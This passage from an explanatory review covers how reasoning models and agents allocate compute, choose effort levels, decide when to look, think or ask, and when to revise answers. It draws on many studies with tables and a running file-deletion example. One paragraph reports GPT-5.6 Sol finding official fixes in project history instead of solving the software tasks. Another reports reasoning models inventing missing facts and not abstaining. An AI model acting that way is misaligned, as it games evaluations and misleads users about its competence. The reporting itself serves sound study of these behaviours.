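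Manvi and colleagues trained the forecasts on about 100,000 answers to mathematics problems for each of three small models. They compared ZIP-RC with majority voting, which generates several answers and picks the most common. They measured computing and waiting time on one combined scale. By that measure, ZIP-RC used less than voting for two of the models and about 2% more for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Model | AIME 2024, voting | AIME 2024, ZIP-RC | Four tests combined, voting | Four tests combined, ZIP-RC |
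|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.1% | 65.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| LFM2 1.2B | 49.6% | 60.9% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| LFM2 350M | 26.9% | 38.8% | 68.8% | 74.1% |

The gains are largest on AIME, although it has only 30 problems. Voting is also a fairly weak baseline. When the model graded its finished answers and the better-graded ones counted for more in the vote, AIME scores rose to between 31% and 59%, which halves the gap for Qwen3 1.7B.

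The forecasts are rough at the beginning of an answer. Manvi and colleagues call them relatively accurate, but the total variation distance between forecast and actual results was 0.45 to 0.48, so the forecast probability of some set of outcomes was off by nearly 50 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from estimating the actual results from 256 attempts per problem. By the end, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the answer was right 82% to 88% of the time.

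Forecasts and checks may be least reliable on the problems that most need them. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to score each reasoning step and steer further work. With ten rounds per problem, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% to 65.4%. The gains were smaller on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, which the researchers attribute to less reliable scores there.

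### Sharing a budget across questions

An agent usually has more than one task to think about, and tokens it spends on one may not be available for the next. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once. It had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam and could skip questions or answer them in any order.

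The study covered seven models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B, Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. It included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how the leading models would do.

A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token. A 5-point question that takes 500 tokens is a better use of a tight budget than a 15-point question that takes 3,000. To see what the models did instead, Fan and colleagues compared the number of tokens the models spent on each question with its points, position and difficulty. They assigned points at random for the comparison with points, and made every question worth the same for the other two. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

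| Correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones. Ignoring how many points each question is worth does no harm when the budget covers every question, but in the longer exams the budget was far too small for that. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the 5-question exams and on 40% in the 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23% of the questions in the longest exams.

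The models also did not save their effort for questions they could answer. Fan and colleagues first gave each model the same questions one at a time, with up to 40,960 tokens for each. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the reasoning went on questions the model had got wrong even when it saw them one at a time. The model was no better than chance at choosing to work on the questions that offered the most points per token.

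Working in order was close to the best strategy when the easiest questions came first and were worth the most. Putting the hardest and least valuable questions first lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 percentage points on average, because they still tended to start at the top.

Telling the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions, but it did not help them put more effort into the valuable ones. Among the five smaller models, the share of questions they worked on in the longest exams rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. An equal split would have been better for long exams. Sharing one budget across 5 questions raised scores by 2.6 points compared with answering each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. With 20 questions, sharing the budget lowered scores by 5.0 points, and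 all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt.

Four of the models showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of short programs. Fan and colleagues estimated which question each part of the reasoning belonged to, mainly from the question numbers that appeared in it, so the figures are approximate. But errors in these estimates seem unlikely to explain such a strong effect of position.

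In this setting, an agent with 20 folders to clear might spend most of its budget on the first few, even if the only folder without a backup came last. Stating the stakes in a prompt doesn't ensure that a model will act on them, as with the penalties that Zong and colleagues announced.

A separate component that manages the work may do better than an instruction to plan. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives an agent an explicit step for deciding what to compute next. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, agents with this step beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. They also used more of their budget, so better choices may not explain all of the improvement.

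### What effort settings change

Most people who use a reasoning model choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high, rather than train the model themselves. Two studies from 2026 disagree about what that choice does. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six kinds of problem at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The effort level made more difference on tasks that took more reasoning, but token counts still varied much more between tasks than between effort levels. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how long a model may think, while training determines how much it thinks about each problem.

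Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested newer models on longer tasks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. They describe effort as a multiplier on computation because, on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. If the setting were only a ceiling, those costs should have been about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for the software repairs it always solved rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

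Both descriptions could be right for the models tested, because developers build the effort setting in different ways. Some train a model to respond to words such as "high", while others interrupt its reasoning at a limit. The tasks also differ. A model doing arithmetic has little to add once it has an answer, but an agent repairing software can always run another check. Sun and colleagues found that agents at higher effort took more steps and used more of them for verification, both when they succeeded and when they failed.

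More effort usually raised the number of tasks solved. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting solved five tasks that it had failed at the second-highest, but failed eight that it had solved there. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. The losses therefore don't prove that more thinking does harm, but a user who chooses the higher setting can still get a worse result.

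Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from GPT-5.6 Sol finding the answer instead of working it out. In the original version of the software test, it read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting. After the researchers removed that history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

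Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On command-line tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the task's history again, so running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

When Sun and colleagues asked the models to pick an effort level from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random. A simple rule worked well, which was to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest if the answer failed a check. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks was 88.6%, compared with 83.0% at its fixed top setting, and its cost was 17.4% lower. Some of the improvement must come from the second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get. The rule also needs a reliable check, which the folder agent lacks.

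The user's waiting time may also cost more than running the model. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. In their example with GPT-5.6 Terra, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting. Their estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it overstates the cost when an agent works in the background.

### When to give up

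Long reasoning can mean that a model is making progress or that it is stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six reasoning models on tasks where both take longer on harder problems. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, because some people gave up after a few moves while those who succeeded tended to keep working. The models showed the opposite pattern, with longer reasoning in failed attempts.

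The value of computation would predict this for people who stop when further thought seems unlikely to help. The models seem to keep going because the problem is hard, even when they are making no progress. Their failed attempts also contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of the same length.

The contrast was less clear on other tasks. Wang found the same directions on a test of intuitive reasoning. On a relational reasoning task, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when he analysed the two groups separately, though a joint analysis still found a difference between them. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than between repeated attempts by the same model.

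Other results are consistent with this but don't separate persistence from difficulty. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote four to six times as much reasoning on failed attempts as on successful ones, but the items it failed may have been harder. *OckBench* (2025) found that token use rises with difficulty and often stays high on problems that models almost never solve. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. An agent that has reasoned for far longer than usual could take that as a sign that more of the same thinking is of little value.

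### Difficulty and stakes

Most of these methods give more computation to harder problems, and their developers trained or tested them on tasks with known answers. Difficulty is a poor guide when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose the folder agent has 1,000 tokens left for checking and must choose between two folders. Checking the one with a backup could cut the chance of a wrong deletion from 15% to 10%, and checking the one without could cut it from 0.4% to 0.2%. The stakes are 2 and 101, so the first check reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 and the second by 0.002 × 101 = 0.20. A rule based on difficulty would choose the first check, even though the second reduces the expected loss by twice as much.

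*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) is an exception because its method allocates reasoning according to the consequences of an error. In one experiment, the researchers assigned questions high or low stakes regardless of difficulty, and varied the ratio of high to low stakes. The table shows how much lower the total loss was when the system allocated computation by stakes instead of difficulty. MATH contains competition problems, and FinQA contains questions about financial reports.

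| High stakes compared with low | MATH | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −28.3% | +2.9% |
| 10 times | −6.5% | +4.4% |
| 30 times | +3.2% | +5.1% |
| 100 times | +11.5% | +5.7% |
| 1,000,000 times | +24.9% | +6.6% |

On MATH, difficulty was a better guide than the stakes until the high stakes were between 10 and 30 times the low ones. On FinQA, the stakes were a slightly better guide even when they were all equal and so carried no information, which suggests that difficulty didn't help there. The crossover point therefore depends on the task. The folder's stakes differ by a factor of about 50, which would be enough on MATH, but we can't infer from that where the crossover is for file management.

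The researchers also compared the two signals without declaring stakes in this way. Consequences were the better guide on two sets of real software repairs, and difficulty was better on MATH. Neither signal clearly helped on FinQA or a set of database questions.

A developer could also make ZIP-RC account for stakes by lowering β, the weight on computing and waiting, when a mistake would be serious. Manvi and colleagues varied β to trade accuracy against computing and waiting, but they did so on mathematics problems in which every error counted the same.

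Doubt about what the user wants is harder to include, because RaM needs the right answer to compute its reward and ZIP-RC's forecasts are trained on answers marked right or wrong. For the folder agent, developers could use records of what past users chose, though these are incomplete and noisy. A forecast trained on them might show that the chance of satisfying the user stays at 90% however long the agent thinks, while one trained only on mathematics might predict that another 1,000 tokens would help.

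## Whether to look, think or ask first

So far, the agent has compared thinking, looking and asking only with acting at once. It also needs to compare these ways of reducing its doubt with one another, because whichever it does first may make the others unnecessary.

Suppose the folder has no backup, but it contains a file of project notes that the agent hasn't opened. Reading the notes lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, and half the time they show what the user wants. Asking a question still lowers it by 0.3, and the user always answers correctly. If the notes show what the user wants, the agent does the right thing and gets 1. If they don't, we assume the agent remains 90% confident that the user wants deletion. Its best option is then to ask, which is worth 0.7. Looking first and asking only if needed is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.80.

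| Plan | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notes, then ask if they settle nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Read the notes, then act without asking | 0.725 | 0.85 |
| Ask at once | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Act at once | 0.55 (archive) | 0.80 (delete) |

The best plan in both columns includes reading the notes. With a backup, the agent should never ask the user, but it should still read the notes. Without a backup, an agent that can't reach the user gains 0.175 by reading the notes before it archives anything.

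Looking first is better than asking at once when the chance that looking makes the question unnecessary, multiplied by the penalty for asking, is greater than the penalty for looking. Here, looking first is better because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is greater than 0.05. If the user is at the keyboard and the penalty for asking is only 0.1, the two plans tie at 0.90.

The same reasoning gives an order for thinking, reading and asking. Suppose a moment's thought subtracts 0.01 from the value of the result and has a one in five chance of finding a message already in the agent's context that settles the matter. If each step either settles everything or changes nothing, and the chances are independent, the agent should start with the step that has the highest chance of success relative to the value it subtracts. The ratios are 0.2/0.01 = 20 for thinking, 0.5/0.05 = 10 for reading and 1/0.3 = 3.3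 for asking. Without a backup, thinking, then reading, then asking is worth 0.83. Swapping the first two steps lowers this only to 0.825, while asking at once gives 0.70. Asking last therefore matters much more than putting the first two steps in the right order.

Inconclusive notes can still be evidence, so the assumption that they leave the agent's confidence unchanged may be wrong. Suppose the notes settle the matter for 54% of users who want deletion but only 10% of those who want an archive. They still settle it about half the time overall, but when they don't, the agent's confidence in deletion should fall from 90% to 82%. Without a backup, the agent asks at either level, so the plan is still worth 0.80. With a backup, it should delete at 90% but ask at 82%. Clear notes can also mislead, and if one in 50 is out of date, a clear note isn't reliable enough to justify deleting a folder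 that has no backup.

### Giving the agent the numbers

Many agents follow a fixed habit instead of making this comparison. *Calibrate-Then-Act* gives two examples: OpenAI's Deep Research, which always asked one round of questions before it searched, and the coding agent SWE-agent, which starts by reading through the existing code. Asking wastes the user's attention when the answer is easy to find, and reading through the code wastes computation when the agent already knows enough.

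The paper tests whether a model chooses better when its prompt states the relevant probabilities as well as the penalties for exploring. Each exploratory step multiplies the agent's final reward by a discount factor below 1. All the tests use Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and none includes a user the agent can ask.

The first task is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The agent can open a box to check it or guess straight away. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, guessing the most likely box is worth 0.6. If each check multiplies the prize's value by 0.9, checking first is worth 0.86, so the agent should check. If each check halves the prize's value, checking first is worth only 0.45 and the agent should guess.

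In the second task, the agent answers questions from PopQA, either from memory or after one search. It was right 22.6% of the time when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did, but searching carried a discount that varied from 0.1 to 0.65. To estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly from memory, the researchers asked for its confidence and corrected the figure with isotonic regression. The correction, which reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, was needed for the comparison to mean much.

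The third task is to read a data file whose format the agent doesn't know. The agent can test one feature of the format at a time, such as which character separates the columns, or guess the format, run its code and see whether it works. A small separate model, trained on past files, used the file's name to estimate probabilities for these features, and guessed each one correctly 67% of the time.

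| Task | Average reward without the probabilities | With the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Files, no extra training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Files, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The best possible policy for the boxes earned 0.649, so the model came close. Part of that gain is unsurprising, since an agent can't use probabilities it doesn't know. But the model earned only 0.436 when it had the probabilities and the researchers turned its reasoning off, which shows that it also needed to reason about them.

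The gains in reward on the other two tasks are small, but the agent's behaviour changed more. Without the probabilities, it always tested the file's format before running any code, however small the penalty for running the code. Reinforcement learning raised its reward but did not change this. With the probabilities, the agent sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often when the penalty for a failed run was large.

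These results look better than those of Zong and colleagues, who announced payoffs to GPT-5 mini and found that it barely responded to them. In their test, the model had to supply its own confidence, while here the prompt supplied it. That difference may partly explain the weak response, though the models and tasks differ too much to be sure. A developer could give the folder agent all four figures: 90% for deletion, a 50% chance that the notes settle the matter, 0.05 for reading them and 0.3 for asking a question. Ordinary code can also compare the plans once those figures are available. The model's own reasoning is more useful when nobody can list the options in advance.

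### More reasoning, fewer questions

A simpler approach is to increase the agent's reasoning effort and hope that it works out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this alongside their own agent, REVOIR. They gave ambiguous questions to agents that alternate between reasoning and acting but don't explicitly estimate the value of a clarification. With GPT-5.4 mini, they tried five effort levels, from none to extra high.

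Above the low setting, these agents asked very few questions, and the correctness of their answers rose at some steps and fell at others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed broadly similar trends. Claude Haiku asked few questions in any setting, and almost none when users could correct its answers. That may be sensible, because a correction can give the agent the information it would have asked for.

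The researchers conclude that the models spend the extra reasoning on writing a better answer, not on considering whether a question would help. That is plausible, but they measured the number of clarifications and the quality of the answers, not the content of the reasoning. A model could also consider asking and decide against it. Gemini often covered several meanings in one long answer, which leaves less need for a question. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read the reasoning and count how often the models consider asking.

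A larger study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in whether models admit that they can't answer. It combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal taste or leave the user's meaning unclear. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model asks for clarification, points out the problem or says that it doesn't know.

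To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which such training concentrates on. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions in these subjects by deleting the facts that came before the question.

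They then varied how many tokens the same two models could use for reasoning. A higher limit made the models more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them even less likely to abstain when they should. This experiment is the closer parallel to REVOIR's test because it changes only the amount of reasoning, not the training.

The pattern has at least two possible causes: the model doesn't detect that something is missing, or it does and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to an inability to reason about uncertainty, but some of their evidence points to the second cause. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable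 but don't explicitly refuse to answer when it isn't.

The usual training reward for right answers could explain this, because a model might be rewarded for inventing the dog's weight but never for asking for it. Kirichenko and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They found that the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, made abstention worse. Changing the reward may help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, so better abstention doesn't have to require longer reasoning.

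*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, and only two of them provide the direct comparison. The judge was another small model, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample. A carefully written system prompt also increased abstention, so the behaviour can be changed. The study doesn't account for stakes, so assuming a dog's weight before giving a dose counts as the same mistake as assuming which film a trivia question refers to.

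At a higher effort setting, the folder agent may write a better deletion command but still not ask the user anything. Developers could reduce this risk by adding a separate step in which the agent chooses between acting and asking by estimating the value of each, before it reasons about how to carry out the task.

### When an answer still helps

On a long task, the agent also has to choose when to ask. If it asks immediately, it may bother the user with a question it could have answered by reading the first file, but if it waits, it may do half the work based on a wrong guess.

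Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what waiting does. They took 84 tasks from which part of the instructions was missing and sorted them by what the agent didn't know:

- **Goal:** what it should produce.
- **Input:** which data it should use.
- **Constraint:** a rule or limit it must respect.
- **Context:** background knowledge about the field or organisation.

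The researchers ran each task with the full instructions, with incomplete instructions, and with the missing part supplied at one of five points. They set these points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the average number of actions the same model took with the full instructions. The missing part came in a message written as if the user had just remembered to mention it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from the skill of knowing when to ask.

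The table shows how often the agents succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with various software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairs to real programs.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
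| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Context, MCP-Atlas | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Context, SWE-Bench Pro | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 67% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as knowing the goal from the start, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Answers about inputs helped less at first and lost their value more gradually. Answers about constraints made no difference there, because the agents nearly always failed even with the full instructions. On the software repairs, knowing the constraint did help, and an early answer helped most.

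There is too little data to interpret the results for context. The MCP-Atlas figures come from five combinations of task and model. In the software repairs, agents did worse with the full instructions than with the incomplete ones, probably by chance.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. The software results contradict this. Even 90% of the way through, answers about goals, inputs and constraints produced more successes than no answer. Some of these repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which may have raised the figures for later answers. But the evidence for harm is also weak on MCP-Atlas, where late answers about the goal did about as well as no answer, and only those about inputs and context ever did clearly worse.

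A third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. Timing had little effect there, partly because the agents succeeded on at most 29% of any kind of task even when they had full instructions. But waiting did waste effort. Of the actions taken before the answer arrived, the share that an agent with full instructions wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% point to 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. This measure overstates the waste if some of those actions taught the agent something useful.

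Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of timing by how far the agent has committed itself:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions already committed)

An action counts as committed if it depended on the missing information. Suppose the agent has ten folders to clear, none with a backup, and a single answer covers them all. At the start, that answer is worth 10 × 0.45 = 4.5. If the agent deletes four folders before it asks, the formula limits the answer's value to 2.7. If it archives those four instead, it can still delete them after hearing from the user, so the answer keeps nearly all its value. How much value the answer loses depends on the share of actions that can't be undone, so an agent that starts with reversible steps can ask later and lose little by it.

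An agent can look first and still ask early, because reading the project notes commits it to nothing. It can read them, ask the user if they don't help, and only then start to change files. If it explores by starting the work instead, for example by writing half a report to find out what is unclear, asking loses much of its value.

In a separate test, the researchers let three models ask whenever they liked. Each model worked through 100 sessions based on seven TheAgentCompany tasks.

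| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asked at the best time. However, the evidence for the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of answers about goals had no measurable effect. The results do show how much asking habits differ between models given the same tasks, and that frequent questions don't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 and Claude differ in too many other ways, though, to blame the questions for the difference in their results. Newer models have since replaced all three.

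Gulati and colleagues also describe two other benchmarks from 2026, LHAW and HiL-Bench. LHAW has 285 tasks with missing details, including the 84 used here. Agents asked at unsuitable moments on LHAW too. GPT-5.2 asked too much and gained the least from each question, while Gemini models asked too little. HiL-Bench penalises agents both for needless questions and for failing to ask when they need help. On both benchmarks, missing details lowered performance, and letting agents ask recovered only part of the loss. Since the simulated users have the missing details, at least some of the remaining loss must come from agents that don't ask, ask about the wrong thing or use the answer poorly.

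### What a coding agent does in practice

All these tests use simulated users or inserted messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead studies real use from late 2025 and early 2026, mainly of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A Claude model classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller, and Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

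This need not conflict with the finding that more reasoning leads to fewer clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the effort a model put into the same questions, while Anthropic compared easy tasks with hard ones. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
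|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
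| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about unclear requests, though a choice between approaches often depends on what the user prefers. If the task needs a password that the agent doesn't have, the agent has to ask for access. In some of the 21% of stops for diagnostic information, the agent may have asked people for results that it could have obtained by running a test itself, in which case looking first would have spared the user a question. Other stops in this group may have concerned systems that the agent couldn't reach.

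Interruptions also depend on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced ones in about 9%, while the share of sessions where users let it act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. So a low interruption rate doesn't show that the agent is asking enough, and a high rate may just mean that people are watching closely.

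Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needlessly. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would ask more questions on them. Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect how often it asks.

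The study doesn't record what the agent would have done without the answer to a question, or how much worse that would have been. We would need to know both to judge whether the question was well chosen. A developer could have the agent note its intended action before each question, then check how often the answer changed that action. Noting only the agent's best guess about what the user wants would not be enough, because an answer can confirm that guess and still change the action, as it does for the folder without a backup.

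## When to revise a finished plan or answer

An agent that has finished a plan can go over it once more before carrying it out. For an ideal reasoner, this would at worst waste some computation. Language models are less reliable, and a second pass fixes some of their mistakes but also spoils some work that was already right. The agent usually can't tell which has happened, so any revision risks making the plan worse.

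### Repairs and harmful flips

Whether the gamble pays depends on how often a revision corrects a wrong answer (the *repair rate*) and how often it makes a *harmful flip*, turning a right answer into a wrong one (the *damage rate*). The agent can revise everything or use a *gate*, a rule that decides from a confidence signal which answers to revise. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the gain in accuracy in this form:

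gain = (share wrong × share of those sent to revision × repair rate) − (share right × share of those sent to revision × damage rate)

Suppose an agent's first answers are right 90% of the time, its repair rate is 35% and its damage rate is 5%. A gate sends 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones to revision. The table gives the results per 100 answers.

| | Repairs | Harmful flips | Gain | Gain if a harmful flip counts five times |
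|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise everything | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 | −19.0 |
| Revise what the gate picks | 2.1 | 0.45 | +1.65 | −0.15 |

The agent is seven times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But nine times as many of its first answers are right as wrong, so revising them all lowers accuracy by one percentage point. At these rates of repairing and spoiling answers, revising everything raises accuracy only if fewer than 87.5% of the first answers are right. A more accurate agent therefore has less to gain from revising, unless it also spoils a smaller share of its right answers.

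The last column reflects the stakes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives harmful flips their own weight and subtracts the computation:

value = repairs − harm weight × harmful flips − cost of computation

The gate in the example no longer gives a net benefit once making a right answer wrong counts about 4.7 times as much as fixing a wrong one. It sends 15 of every 100 answers to revision. If the tokens for one revision are worth 2% of a right answer, computation lowers the net gain by another 0.3 points, compared with 2 points for revising every answer.

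For the folder agent, the harm weight depends on the direction of the change. Without a backup, changing the plan from "archive" to "delete" gains 0.5 if the user wanted deletion and loses 101 if they wanted an archive, so a harmful flip counts 202 times as much as a repair. In the other direction, a repair gains 101 and a harmful flip loses 0.5. The agent could accept most changes towards the reversible action and refuse most changes towards the irreversible one. It would have to write the revision before applying this rule, so the rule could not save computation, unlike a gate that uses only the first answer.

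### What happened with 29 models

Zhang asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without giving them any new information. The tests were easy math word problems (GSM8K), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations (Corr2Cause).

| Test | Models tested | Models that lost accuracy when they revised everything |
|---|---|---|
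| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

Llama-3.1-70B's results on BoolQ were very close to the example above. Its first answers were right 89.3% of the time. The second pass corrected 35.0% of the wrong answers (122) but spoiled 5.4% of the right ones (159), which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

Revision can also make many correct answers wrong even when it greatly improves overall accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers on GSM8K, it corrected 381 and spoiled 44, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. But those 44 were 19.1% of the answers it had initially got right.

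The wording of the request also affects accuracy. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers led them to spoil more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

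Zhang then trained gates to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. The gates used signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the expected format.

| Model and test | First answers | Revise everything | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

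The gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but blocked a gain of 27.6 points for Qwen3-Coder. A gate has to recognise a wrong answer and also predict whether a second attempt will fix it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate appears to add 26 points, but nearly all of that comes from the revision itself. A developer should therefore compare a gate with revising everything as well as with never revising.

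Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to the settings that produced it, so Zhang can't rule out that the test questions influenced how the gates were fitted. The study also left out the leading commercial models.

Every comparison in Zhang counts a harmful flip the same as a repair and ignores the computation used. Zhang lists the repairs and harmful flips for six combinations of model and test, and revising every answer raised accuracy in five of them. By a rough calculation from those counts, three of the five gains would become losses if a harmful flip counted five times as much as a repair. Zhang chose the six combinations as illustrations, so others may show a different proportion.

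### Answers that only became readable

Some apparent self-correction comes from the model finishing its answer rather than reasoning better. An automatic grader searches the model's text for a final answer and marks the response wrong if the model ran out of tokens before stating one. A second pass gives the model another chance to finish, so the score rises even if the model would have given the same answer the first time with enough tokens.

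Chen, Qu and Wang measured this with Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 12B, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. They split each change in accuracy into the part from changes between two readable answers and the part from changes in whether the program could read an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 14.5 points. Of those points, 13.8 came from answers that became readable and 0.7 from changes between readable answers.

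The same effect can make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points with an early set of prompts that often cut answers short, but raised it by 8.0 points with better prompts. Among answers that were readable both before and after revision, revising did slightly more harm than good under the better prompts.

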